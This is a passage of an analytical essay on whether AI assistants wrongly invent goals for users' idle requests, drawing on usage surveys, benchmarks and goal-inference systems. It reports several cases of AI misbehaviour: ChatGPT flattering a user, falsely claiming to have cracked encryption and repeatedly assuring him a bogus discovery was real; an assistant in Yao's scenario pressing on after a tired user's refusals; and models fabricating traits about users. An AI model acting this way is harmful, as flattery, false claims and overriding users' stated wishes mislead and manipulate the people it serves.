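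"Personal" here means only that a conversation was neither work nor coursework. The most common personal subject was health, and someone who asks what a newly prescribed medicine does has a practical reason for asking. In Pakistan the largest group of conversations was translation between Urdu and English, at 7.2%. Curiosity is a more likely motive in Nigeria's second-largest group, current affairs at 7.0%, although people also follow the news for practical reasons.

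The share of conversations classed as Expressing grew from a few percent to about a fifth in each country. The arrival of new kinds of users does not fully explain this growth, because the share also rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points among 449 people whose early and later months the researchers could compare.

One of the two researchers then read 400 of these expressive conversations and found that nearly all of them included a request as well as emotion. A conversation could be labeled expressive and still include a request because the label went to its most frequent kind of message. In one, a Nigerian user had paid a huge sum to an online seller who then stopped replying, and asked what to do, which was clearly a gap in a plan.

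The mix can change within a few months. Anthropic (2026) reported that personal use of its assistant Claude rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. This was partly because students in some countries were on holiday and partly because more casual users signed up. As in the four-country study, "personal" meant any use other than work or coursework.

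### At the office

We would expect the fewest idle requests in office software. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 175,274 prompts to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the assistant supplied with Microsoft's office programs. The prompts came from one week in February 2026, one from each conversation, and a language model sorted them by purpose. Only a little over 2% were for informal exchange or entertainment.

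This is the strongest evidence for the plan model among the usage figures. A person revising a report for their manager has usually decided to send it, and will have to finish it some other way if the assistant fails. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) also supports the model. It reports that people at work are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something as people outside work.

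Still, the 2% of prompts that were for entertainment is not the unplanned share at the office, because other categories can include unplanned requests. If an employee asked about the Moon between meetings out of curiosity, the prompt would count as "information inquiry", which together with editing made up almost 60% of prompts. About 8% more were ambiguous or fitted no category.

Counts and colleagues also estimate that about 10% of use was personal. So even if all the informal and entertaining prompts were personal, roughly four-fifths of personal use was for something else, such as errands.

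### Surveys, and play that researchers misread

Surveys could in principle do better, because users know whether their requests were part of a plan, but the available answers tend to describe practical uses. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 and asked those who used chatbots regularly about five kinds of use. The table shows how many did each at least occasionally.

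| Kind of use | Regular users |
|---|---|
| Practical tasks, including factual searches | 91.3% |
| Collaboration and planning, including recommendations for TV or travel | 75.1% |
| Personal and emotional support | 31% |
| Deep and meaningful conversation | 24.9% |
| Role-play and character-based interaction | 14% |

Someone who uses a chatbot mainly to settle idle questions would have to call those factual searches and tick the box for practical tasks. The list has no option for fun or curiosity. The percentages are also shares of people, so the 14% who role-play might send one such message a month or fifty a day. (The participants came from an online research panel, and were probably more at home with chatbots than most people in Britain.)

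Young people seem to use AI for fun quite often. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, cite a survey in which 63% of children aged 8 to 15 said they used AI "for fun", more than said they used it for work or study. Their own study analyzed what 4,172 people wrote on the official Discord server of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, many of them made by other users. Half of the most engaged users were aged 13 to 17, and 59% had created characters.

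Blake and colleagues found three broad reasons for using the characters: managing one's feelings (restoration), creative experiment (exploration), and working out who one is (transformation). Some of these users have a further goal. For example, a teenager who talks to a comforting character after a bad day wants to feel better, but need not have a structured plan and might well do something else if the character were annoying. Creating a character can take a good deal of planning, though. The study shows that play is central for these keen users, but it cannot be used to work out what share of requests are unplanned, even on Character.AI. It also describes the service before November 2025, when the company stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with characters.

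The researchers also argue that other studies misclassify play. According to them, Anthropic's analysis of conversations with Claude found groups of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, but its classifiers frequently labeled the games as harmful content. They suspect that some research on the harms of chatbots has similarly mistaken teenagers' trolling for distress. If they are right, counts of playful use are probably too low. Their examples don't show that anyone has mistaken idle questions for parts of a plan, though that error could easily occur too when a label depends on guessing intentions.

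*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did include curiosity, along with companionship, entertainment and productivity, when it asked 1,182 American adults for their main reason for using Character.AI. The responses showed that these uses often went together, so a second survey about a year later had people rate each reason separately. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of messages from 36 undergraduates, also notes that a single interaction may serve academic, emotional and logistical needs at once.

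### What Wikipedia readers said

The best evidence about why people look things up predates ChatGPT and concerns Wikipedia. *Why We Read Wikipedia* (2017) surveyed readers of the English edition about why they had come and found no clearly dominant reason. External reasons, such as work or school, were common, and so was wanting to learn for its own sake.

A follow-up, *Why the World Reads Wikipedia* (2018), covered 14 languages. In most of them, readers most often came to learn for its own sake, but in English and a few others they most often came because of something they had come across in the media. The share who came out of boredom or at random varied especially widely between languages, as did the share who came for work or school.

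The researchers also matched the answers to logs of what people did on the site. Bored readers tended to have long sessions and move quickly from one article to the next, while people reading for work or school tended to use the desktop site and move slowly. Bored readers were also especially likely to want an overview of a topic, whereas quick fact checks were linked more often than expected to conversations and to work or school. On Wikipedia, then, short factual questions like the one about the Moon often had a use, even though they look like idle curiosity.

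These surveys support the objection better than any of the message counts, since they show that many people look things up out of interest or boredom. But they don't measure whether those people had a plan, and someone can have one while learning for its own sake, like the person who spent a winter reading about Byzantium before an exhibition. Wikipedia also can't write a cover letter or book a train, so surveys of its readers are most informative about assistant use that resembles looking things up.

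### Measuring it directly

The objection's claim that many requests belong to no plan is plausible, but no study seems to have measured this. Unplanned requests are probably common where people come to chat, play or look things up, and much rarer in office software.

One could measure it fairly simply, by copying the Wikipedia researchers and asking people while they are using the service. The study might go like this:

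1. **Choosing requests.** The researchers pick requests at random in several settings, such as office software, a general assistant and a character app. They take one from each person, because a few people send a large part of the messages. In the four-country study, the average participant had 162 conversations but the median participant had 60. Pinning down the share in one setting to within three percentage points would take about 1,100 people.
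2. **Asking at the right moment.** The question appears after the user has sent the request and before they see the reply. If it came later, a good answer might already have given them a purpose they did not start with.
3. **Asking about dependence.** The question is "If you get no useful answer, will that affect anything else you have already decided to do?" Users can say yes, no, or that they haven't decided yet. Those who say yes name the thing affected, so that the researchers can set aside answers like "having a nice evening".
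4. **Testing the wording.** A random half of the users instead get the question "What is this for?" Some people will probably supply a purpose just because someone has asked for one, and the difference between the two groups would show roughly how many.
5. **Checking what people do.** With the users' permission, the assistant holds back some harmless answers for a day. The pupil with the scale model has to look elsewhere, while many walkers will have forgotten the Moon by morning. Some curious people will look it up anyway, so this can only be a check on what users say.

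The researchers should report each setting separately, because the overall figure could change even if the share in each setting stayed the same. Suppose that 10% of requests in office software and 40% of requests to a general assistant are unplanned. If people divide their requests equally between the two, the overall share is 25%. If three-quarters of requests later go to office software, it falls to 17.5%. Something like this may already be happening, since Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical requests fell as a share of ChatGPT messages partly because programmers moved to other tools.

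The hardest part would be keeping the study from changing what it measures. People who know that a researcher may ask about their next message might hesitate to make a frivolous request, such as for a song about a toaster. Asking each person only once, at an unpredictable time, would reduce the problem. But people who make frivolous requests may also be more likely to refuse to take part.

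## Whether assuming a plan makes assistants invent goals

The objection also depends on assistants mishandling unplanned requests by inventing plans for them. It is easy to show how this could happen, but harder to show that it does.

### A candidate missing from the list

The station clerk inferred the traveller's goal from a question by starting with a list of goals the traveller might have. Suppose an assistant does the same with "How far away is the Moon?" In this invented example, 20% of the people who send that message are doing schoolwork, 10% are writing a story, 5% are thinking of buying a telescope, and 65% have no further plan. Suppose also that they would all word the question the same way, so the wording is no clue to who is asking.

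| Candidate | Probability before the question | After, with all four listed | After, with "no further plan" left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork | 0.20 | 20% | 57% |
| Writing a story | 0.10 | 10% | 29% |
| Buying a telescope | 0.05 | 5% | 14% |
| No further plan | 0.65 | 65% | not listed |

With all four candidates listed, the assistant ends with the same probabilities it started with, which is right, since it has learned nothing. If "no further plan" is left off the list, the other three have to add up to 100%, so each becomes nearly three times as probable even though the user and the message are the same. An assistant that acts on any goal that seems more likely than not will then treat the user as a pupil, and it will be wrong about four users in five.

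If the user asks for the distance at a scale of one to a billion, and people doing schoolwork are ten times as likely as anyone else to put it that way, the probability of schoolwork rises to 71% with all four candidates listed. That is higher than 57%, but this time the user's wording is evidence for it.

Adding "no further plan" as a candidate does not help much if the assistant treats it as a rare exception. If it starts at 5% instead of 65%, and the other three candidates share the rest in the same proportions, schoolwork still comes out at 54%.

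A language model doesn't need to keep a list like this. But an instruction to work out what the user is trying to achieve could have the same effect if the model takes it to mean that the user must have a goal.

### Expecting people to choose well

An assistant can also go wrong by expecting people to act more sensibly than they do.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested for this tendency in five long-superseded models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The models had to predict what real people had chosen in 9,831 recorded choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. Liu and colleagues compared the predictions with those of a simple rule that multiplies each payoff by its probability, adds up the results for each gamble, and picks the gamble with the higher total.

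People followed the rule only loosely, with a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, it gave less rational predictions, which were closer to what the people had done. Models that answered without reasoning first were less consistent and sometimes seem to have ignored the probabilities.

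The researchers also tested how models infer preferences from choices. Models saw 47 choices between groups of candies and judged how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices had a 0.97 correlation with people's ranking. People also tend to interpret others' choices as more rational than they are, so a model that overestimates how rational a choice was may be making the same mistake as a human helper.

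Somewhat later models did something similar in a game studied in *Strategizing with AI* (2025). Players pick a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. If everyone reasoned perfectly, everyone would pick 0, but real players usually stop reasoning well before that. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* says the models overestimated their human opponents, whether students or scientists, and often lost by playing "too smart". The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* reports that the models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

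Work from 2026 mostly concerns the models' own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering choose the option with the highest expected gain unless their instructions say otherwise. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) found that 12 models were easily swayed when choosing between products. On average, they were more than twice as likely to pick the expensive version after a cue that suggested pleasure, such as having earned a treat, as after a practical one. Neither result shows whether current models still overrate the rationality of other people.

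Even if assistants overrate people's rationality, that is different from inventing goals for them. The people choosing between gambles all wanted money, and the models were wrong only about how well they would pursue it. This error seems more likely to cause trouble for users who do have plans. Somebody might ask for trains after nine because nine was the first time that came to mind, and an assistant that treated it as a firm limit would leave out a much better train at 8:50.

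### What assistants make up about their users

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tests this more directly by measuring how often assistants make claims about a user that go beyond what the user has told them. Its test, MirageBench, has 150 invented users, each with a profile of 15 attributes, but the assistant sees only three facts about each user. One user is a software engineer in Seattle who went rock climbing last weekend and whose cat knocked over the coffee. The researchers told 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to use such facts to help the user and to be specific and personalized. Each model did six tasks for every user, such as choosing a birthday gift.

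Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted as judge. It picked out every claim that a response made about the user and put it in one of four categories:

- **Grounded.** The user said it. The engineer enjoys rock climbing.
- **Reasonable.** It is one common-sense step from what the user said. Somebody still watching a series at four in the morning may be a night owl.
- **Stereotype.** It rests on what people of that kind are supposed to be like. A software engineer must have a modern, functional apartment.
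- **Fabricated.** Nothing supports it. The engineer is looking for a partner who shares a passion for adventure.

Sun and colleagues count stereotyped and fabricated claims as over-inference. To check the judge, they had a person label 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers. The person and the judge agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

Every model over-inferred, from 35% of claims for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for the small model Qwen3-8B. The average was about 42%, and roughly three-quarters of that was fabrication. The rate varied widely by task.

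| Task | Claims that went beyond the evidence |
|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 39.8% |
| Suggest a weekend itinerary | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 27.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives the top figure as 59%.)

These percentages don't measure how often assistants invent goals, because the researchers do not count goals separately and most of the claims in the paper's examples concern the user's tastes, character or furniture. The tasks also encourage invention, since a user who asks an assistant to describe a home it has never seen is asking it to guess. Similarly, a letter of recommendation has to praise some achievement, and three remarks about work, hobbies and a cat do not include one.

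The scoring is also strict. If a user asks for a weekend itinerary and the response assumes they are planning a weekend trip, the judge marks this as fabricated, because only the three facts count as evidence. Sun and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that an assistant has no special access to what users intend, though they accept that it makes the figure for such tasks an upper bound. But the rule is a poor test of plan inference, because a request is evidence about a plan.

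The study supports the objection in one respect. When the same models only had to list what they could infer from the three facts and give their reasons, the judge found fault with only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims. So the models could mostly tell what the facts supported, and they made things up when they had to produce something personal. This is roughly what the objection predicts of an assistant that has to find a plan. But asking for reasons probably also makes a model more careful, and none of the six tasks was a plain question like the one about the Moon.

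The models were unreliable when asked to check their own responses afterwards. Qwen3-8B flagged over-inference in 13% of its claims, while the judge found it in 49%. Kimi-K2.5 flagged more than the judge did.

Sun and colleagues also ran a small trial, with only two invented users, in which the models kept notes on a user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's notes grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125. The researchers had told the models to keep earlier notes unless a new message contradicted them, so some growth was inevitable. But they found no case of a model dropping a note because of a contradiction. GPT-5.5's notes still listed one user as having an "urban professional lifestyle" after that user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

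Notes like these could make the missing-candidate mistake worse. If an assistant records that the walker is doing a school project, and the next day the walker asks about tides, the question will look like more schoolwork.

### A refusal taken for a wish to go on

An assistant can also hold on to a plan that the user is trying to drop. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, describes an office worker who has made a serious mistake and has to give the manager a written explanation by morning. At midnight the worker asks an assistant for help, but soon says they are too tired and don't want to write it. The assistant sympathizes, lists the worker's past achievements and offers an outline. After several more refusals, it remarks that the worker could have closed the window, but "you're still here, talking with me, arguing with me." The worker gives in, finishes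 the report in half an hour and is rather proud of it.

Yao calls this "intention override". The assistant has taken the refusals and the continuing conversation as signs that the worker wants to write the report. Yao compares this to concluding that people who scroll through their phones late at night want to stay up late.

Yao's explanation is that an assistant's guesses about a user stay in the conversation and feed into its next guesses. Over time, these guesses outweigh what the user has just typed. Eventually the assistant interprets even a correction to fit its old guess, so when the user says "I'm tired", it only looks for an easier way to write the report. Yao also thinks that assistants settle on whatever replies keep users talking.

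Almost all of this is theory. Yao says the account rests mainly on direct observation of long-term use and that no controlled experiment has tested it. Yao presents the midnight conversation as a scene for the reader to imagine and calls such scenes common, but gives no count of them. The MirageBench trial lends some support to the idea that guesses pile up, but not to the claim that they end up overriding refusals.

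Unlike the walker, the worker had a plan, since they asked for help with a report that was due. People don't abandon a plan every time they feel tired, so the assistant could reasonably have asked once whether they were sure. Its mistake was failing to consider that the worker might have decided not to write the report. The worker did then write it, but this doesn't show that they had wanted to all along, because the assistant had already spent some time persuading them.

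### A question about pi

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living outside Toronto, watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son. Afterwards he "idly opened" ChatGPT to read more, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026). Three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation later, he believed he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could take down the internet. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reconstructed what happened for the New York Times that August, in an article DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*.

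The conversation began when Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. They moved on to physics, and Brooks remarked that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Together they developed his ideas into a "framework", which ChatGPT said could be useful in logistics, astronomy and cryptography. It then claimed to have cracked standard encryption with the framework and told Brooks to warn people. It drafted messages to security experts and government agencies, and suggested that he call himself an "independent security researcher" on LinkedIn. Later it supplied business plans and links to laboratory equipment.

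Flattery may explain this case better than goal imputation, though it looks like a very bad case of the latter, since Brooks asked an idle question about pi and ended up with a mission that ChatGPT had largely written. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, described the early replies as "pretty straightforward and accurate". The trouble began later, when ChatGPT started to praise Brooks's ideas. Only the month before, OpenAI had reversed an update because it made ChatGPT flatter people too much. Toner points out that people rate the replies used in training and tend to like being told they are great.

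Brooks also told ChatGPT quite clearly that he wanted to know whether the discovery was real. He asked more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. Serving that goal meant telling him the truth, so at these moments ChatGPT failed by ignoring a goal he had stated, not by imagining one.

However, flattery alone doesn't explain the letters and the laboratory, because a flatterer could have admired the formula and done nothing more. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on whatever has already happened in the scene. In a story about a world-changing discovery, the next step is to warn the authorities. If she is right, ChatGPT was continuing a story more than working out what Brooks wanted, and he adopted the story's aims as his own. From then on he did have a plan, and drafting the emails served it well, but the plan depended on a false belief.

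The journalists also gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash short excerpts from the conversation and asked them to continue. Both responded much as ChatGPT had. But when Brooks described his discovery to Gemini in a new conversation, Gemini put the chance that it was true at close to zero. This suggests that the earlier conversation strongly affected the replies. The excerpts would have contained both the praise and the mission, though, so the test cannot separate their effects. To do that, someone would have to remove the praise from the transcript, keep the mission, and see whether the models still went along with it.

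Other causes may have contributed. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation saw signs of a manic episode, although Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. The case is weak evidence that looking for plans makes assistants invent them, and much better evidence that an assistant can talk somebody into a plan.

### Purposes that assistants miss

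Assistants can also make the opposite mistake of answering a request literally and missing its real purpose. In one of Yao's examples, a user reports that some code throws an error and asks the assistant to take a look. A literal assistant would look at the error and confirm that it was there, but the user almost certainly wants to know what caused it and how to fix it. Yao argues that an assistant that kept answering this way would gradually lose its users. This is plausible, but the paper has no data on it.

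MirageBench could not detect this mistake because it counts only the claims assistants make about users. An assistant that made no such claims would get a perfect score, even if it suggested the same scented candle to all 150 people.

Sikes and Sreedharan's planning puzzles come closer to testing this, since a model can either miss goals or invent them. Missed goals seem to have been the bigger problem, at least before the models asked any questions, but every simulated user was pursuing a goal.

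The evidence therefore does not show which error is more common in ordinary use, and the answer probably varies from place to place. As a hypothetical example, suppose an assistant invents a goal for 10% of unplanned requests and misses the purpose of 20% of planned ones. If 65 of every 100 requests are unplanned, as in the Moon example, it will invent about seven goals and miss seven purposes. In an office where only 10 of every 100 requests are unplanned, it will invent one goal and miss 18 purposes.

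## How to tell planned requests from unplanned ones

Assistants would invent fewer goals for users and miss fewer of their actual purposes if they could tell which requests belonged to plans. An assistant never observes a plan directly, so it must infer whether one exists from the user's words, the user's reactions to its replies, and the setting, which are useful but sometimes misleading.

### Eight signs

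A deadline or other constraint usually comes from something else the user has settled. Someone who needs a train between ten and one on Friday has other plans that day that the train must fit. But people also set themselves limits for fun, as the children did when they kept to the spiral. A request for a shanty about a toaster in exactly four verses, without the letter E, has strict constraints but no purpose beyond the song.

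Names of people and files can also be signs of a plan. "Make this shorter for Priya" suggests that Priya is waiting for it, and a request to fix the totals in a budget file concerns a file that already has a use. But people also write silly poems for named friends and tinker with old files.

If a user says a reply doesn't meet a standard, such as a 200-word limit, the standard often comes from a teacher, an employer or a form. Someone who complains that a limerick doesn't scan is also applying a standard, but may just want a good limerick.

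References to earlier steps, such as "now that the hotel is booked", show that a request continues an earlier activity, but not how far that activity extends. A user who asks for another verse of a song "after the one about the crumb tray" has a plan for the song but may not have one for the rest of the evening.

An abrupt change of topic suggests that the new question does not serve the old task, as when a student breaks off from studying to ask about the Moon. But somebody planning a wedding can jump from flowers to parking permits without leaving the plan. The assistant's manner also affects how much people move between kinds of message. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which about half of 9,586 new users of the chatbot platform Agnes AI got a warm, engaging persona and the rest a concise, neutral one, with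 the same model underneath. Among users who opened with social talk, the warm persona raised the measured variety of these moves by 11.8%. Among those who opened by seeking information, it seemed instead to keep them on the same kind of message, though the evidence for this was weaker.

A joke suggests that the user is not relying on the answer, but people joke about serious things too. Someone who wants a resignation letter "before I set fire to the printer" probably does mean to resign. The opposite mistake is to replace a joke with something sensible. In its instructions for a model that scores imitations of a person's next message, *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) warns against rewarding a useful-looking goal where the person would probably have made a joke or an aside.

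How the user responds to an offered next step is informative because the response comes after the assistant has guessed at a plan. If the assistant offers to look for trains and the user replies "yes, after ten", the guess was probably right. But a bored user may accept a guide to telescopes just because it was offered, and a user who ignores the offer to look for trains may have already booked one. It can also be hard to agree on what counts as an offer. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports agreement between labels for events in conversations using kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.81 for whether the assistant had acknowledged a correction, but 0.48 for whether it had offered to elaborate and 0.41 for whether it had offered options.

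Finally, the product in which a request arrives can help show whether it was planned. A question typed into office software is more likely to be part of a plan than the same question put to a fictional character, although employees also ask things out of curiosity. The mix of requests within a product can also change quickly. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024 and found that simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten. Individual users changed their habits very little, and the shift came mostly from new users who behaved differently. A person's own history may therefore be a steadier guide than the product.

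### Adding up the signs

To combine signs, an assistant can use the same kind of reasoning as the station clerk. It is easiest with odds, which compare the chance that there is a plan with the chance that there isn't:

odds after the sign = odds before × P(sign | plan) / P(sign | no plan)

All the numbers in this example are invented. A question about the distance to the Moon has a 35% chance of belonging to a plan, so the odds are 0.35 / 0.65, or about 0.54. The user then adds "I need it for Friday", which people with a plan are 15 times as likely to add as people without one. The odds rise to 0.54 × 15, or about 8.1, which is a probability of 8.1 / 9.1, or about 0.89.

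That is the probability that the request belongs to some plan, not to a particular one. Before the remark, schoolwork accounted for 20 of the 35 percentage points, so if the remark is equally likely with every plan, the probability of schoolwork is now about 51%. The assistant can be fairly confident that the answer matters on Friday and still be unsure what the user needs it for.

The starting point matters a great deal. If the remark is equally telling everywhere, it has these effects:

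| Where the question arrives | Chance of a plan before | Chance after "I need it for Friday" |
|---|---|---|
| An app for chatting with invented characters | 5% | 44% |
| A general assistant | 35% | 89% |
| Office software | 90% | 99% |

An assistant can infer much less from a person not mentioning Friday than from a person mentioning it. Suppose 30% of people with a plan mention Friday, and 2% of people without one do. Out of 1,000 people who ask a general assistant about the Moon, 350 have a plan. Of those, 105 mention Friday, as do 13 of the other 650. So 89% of the people who mention Friday have a plan, and 28% of the 882 who don't mention it do. An assistant that assumed a plan only when someone mentioned Friday would be right about 742 of the 1,000 people, compared with 650 if it never assumed one. It would miss 245 of the 350 people with plans.

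Signs also overlap, so an assistant can't simply multiply their factors together. Suppose someone with a plan is 20 times as likely to mention Mr. Patel's class as someone without one. Multiplying the odds of 8.1 to 1 by 20 gives about 160 to 1. But people with a class on Friday tend to mention both the class and the day, so once the assistant has counted Friday, the right factor for the class may be only 3, which gives odds of about 24 to 1.

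One sign can cancel another. If the user says they need the distance for Friday "because I'm moving there to get away from my brother-in-law", the deadline is part of the joke and the factor of 15 no longer applies.

### What search engines can detect

Researchers who study search engines have tried to draw a related distinction between lookup, where the searcher wants something definite, and exploratory search, where the searcher wants to learn about or investigate a subject and cannot say in advance when the search will be finished.

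Athukorala, Głowacka and colleagues (2016), in *Is Exploratory Search Different?*, tested whether a search system could tell exploratory searches from lookups by the searcher's behavior alone. They gave 32 computer science researchers six kinds of task from a framework published in 2006, to be done with a tool much like Google Scholar. Two tasks were clearly exploratory, two clearly lookup, and two borderline. The table shows averages for the first query, before the searcher tried another.

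| Task | Kind | Time on first query | Results clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn about a topic for a new project | Exploratory | 493 seconds | 1.8 |
| Plan a talk | Exploratory | 241 seconds | 1.1 |
| Compare two methods for an essay | Borderline exploratory | 219 seconds | 1.2 |
| Find how the first paper on a term defined it | Lookup | 116 seconds | 0.8 |
| Find a particular paper | Lookup | 191 seconds | 0.9 |
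| List three common methods | Borderline lookup | 197 seconds | 0.9 |

The most useful signs that people were exploring rather than looking something up were a shorter first query, scrolling further, and taking longer overall. Explorers also typed vaguer queries, such as "reinforcement learning", while people looking something up typed things like "first article defining SVM". Where people looked before their first click did not help distinguish the two groups.

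Athukorala and colleagues then trained a program to guess the kind of search. They left out the total time, because a system cannot know it while the person is still searching. The program was right 85% of the time on the four clear-cut tasks, where guessing would give 50%, but only 60.3% of the time on all six. Accuracy rose to 75.6% when the researchers relabeled the "list three methods" task as exploratory, since people doing it kept checking their answers and behaved much like explorers. The lower figures are probably nearer to everyday searching, since the researchers cite earlier work in which more than 80% of web searches were mixed in this way.

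Even a perfect program of this kind would not separate planned requests from unplanned ones. Planning a talk counts as exploratory here, yet someone who has agreed to give a talk has a structured plan. The two distinctions cut across each other:

| | Planned | Unplanned |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | The pupil asks how far away the Moon is | The walker asks how far away the Moon is |
| Exploratory | A student looks for a dissertation topic by June | Someone asks about Byzantium on a whim |

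*Searching the literature* (2022) notes that researchers have little consensus on what exploratory search means. They often study it by having people review the literature on a subject, although other fields regard a literature review as a structured process with a clear goal. Everyone in the 2016 experiment was doing a task they had agreed to do, so the experiment included no idle searches. The Wikipedia surveys come closer to the right distinction because researchers asked readers about boredom and work, then compared how bored readers and those reading for work moved around the site.

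### A placeholder for a missing goal

An assistant that keeps a list of possible goals needs a way to register that none of them fits. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) describe a system called GOOD that can do this. They cite Bratman's idea that people fill in their plans over time as an inspiration for keeping the list open to change.

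The list starts with a single entry, "Baseline", which stands for some other goal that the system has not defined. After that, the system works in rounds:

1. **Adding.** A language model reads the conversation and proposes new sets of goals, which can include plausible ones the user never mentioned. Somebody shopping for a cake might get one set with "vanilla cake for 12" and another that adds "no dairy".
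2. **Removing.** The model drops sets that have become irrelevant, unreasonable, unsafe or repetitive. It may not drop Baseline.
3. **Ranking.** In one version, the model compares pairs of sets and says which better represents what the user wants. The winner gets two points for winning and the loser two points for losing. If both look equally likely, both are credited with a win, and if both look equally unlikely, both take a loss.
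4. **Acting.** The system acts on a set whose estimated win rate is at least 85%, provided the estimate is not too uncertain. It can ask the user about the others.

The estimated win rate is (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2), with wins and losses counted in points. A set that wins three comparisons (six points) and loses none has a rate of 7/8, or 87.5%, which is enough. With one loss, it would need eight wins, for a rate of 17/20. Baseline should win when its rival looks unlikely, because the model is instructed to choose it in that case.

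Ma and colleagues tested the ranking method separately on 30 multiple-choice questions, treating the correct answer as the true goal. When the list of 20 candidates was certain to include the correct answer, comparing pairs picked it every time, while asking a model for the most likely candidate worked about 60% of the time. When a model had to write the candidates itself, and the correct one might not appear, comparing pairs succeeded only 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods. So the system was very good at choosing from a list that contained the answer but had trouble producing such a list. This test gave no credit for noticing that the right answer was missing, which is what Baseline is for.

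They also tested the whole system on grocery shopping, household robots and coding, with a language model simulating the users. In each area, at least one version of the system matched or beat assistants that kept no list of goals, at a slightly higher cost per round. Language models did most of the scoring, but in a small check, people's scores ranked the methods in much the same order.

Nearly all the simulated users liked casual conversation, according to their profiles, but every one had a task, so the tests do not show what GOOD would do with the walker. GOOD's baseline entry means "a goal not on the list", not "no further goal", so an assistant that settled on it would probably keep asking questions. A system for general use would need separate entries for these two cases.

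### Labels for "none"

Classifiers, programs that sort messages into categories, have the same need. Several recent ones have a category for messages that don't fit the others, but it rarely means that a request belongs to no plan.

Li and colleagues sorted messages on Agnes AI into carrying out tasks, socializing and exploring knowledge. A fourth label, "Non-Substantive", covered messages such as a lone question mark or "asdfgh". A program first grouped the messages by topic, a language model then helped label them, and Li and colleagues reviewed the results by hand. By these definitions, the walker and the pupil would both be exploring knowledge.

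Other schemes require a single goal. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) includes instructions for summarizing what a user wanted, so that a model can later imitate the user, and the summary must start with one overall goal. In one sample conversation, somebody asks whether antihistamines cause weight gain and then how much weight they could lose by giving up sugar for 40 days. The sample answer combines these into a wish for information about strategies. That may be correct, but the person could also have been worrying about a medicine and then wondering idly about sugar. The instructions in *ShareChat* (2025) are more cautious because they require separate intentions, in order. Their example gives reversing a list in Python and checking the weather in Tokyo, with no purpose covering both.

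If a labeling scheme has no category for aimless conversations, they get misleading labels. Hicke and Tomlinson had a model judge whether users had completed their main task. When people checked the WildChat conversations that the model had marked incomplete, they found that many of the users had no concrete task and had, for instance, just said "Hi". Two human labelers judging completion agreed on only 62% of conversations, with a kappa of 0.25. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat the label as a rough measure of how concrete a task was.

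People given a "none" option may still disagree on when to use it. In *Why2Speak* (2026), two people sorted 120 contributions to discussions by type, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. One chose "none" seven times and the other once. Leaving those items out barely improved their agreement, with kappa still only 0.23. The paper points out that an automatic labeler cannot be more reliable than the scheme it applies.

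People may also lean towards seeing tasks. For *From Words to Wisdom* (2025), two labelers sorted what students said into four categories (building knowledge, producing work for a task, uncertain and other) and reached a kappa of 0.45. In 133 cases, one labeler chose "producing work" and the other chose "other". The same person chose "producing work" in 125 of them.

Descriptions of a purpose are harder to score when there are no fixed categories. The labelers in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) saw only the prompt and wrote one sentence on what each user was after. A program then scored how similar pairs of sentences were in meaning, with 1 for the closest match. The labelers' descriptions of the same prompt scored an average of 0.62 against each other, and a small language model's descriptions scored 0.50 against the labelers'. The prompts were difficult cases chosen for safety research,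 so agreement might be closer on ordinary requests.

None of these studies asked anyone to judge whether a request belonged to a structured plan. Their labelers often disagreed about questions that seem simpler, so they would probably often disagree about this one too.

### What no classifier can recover

Even the best classifier would misjudge some requests, because the walker and the pupil send the same message. If 35% of the people who send it have a plan, an assistant that has only the message can do no better than assume that nobody does, and it will be wrong 35% of the time.

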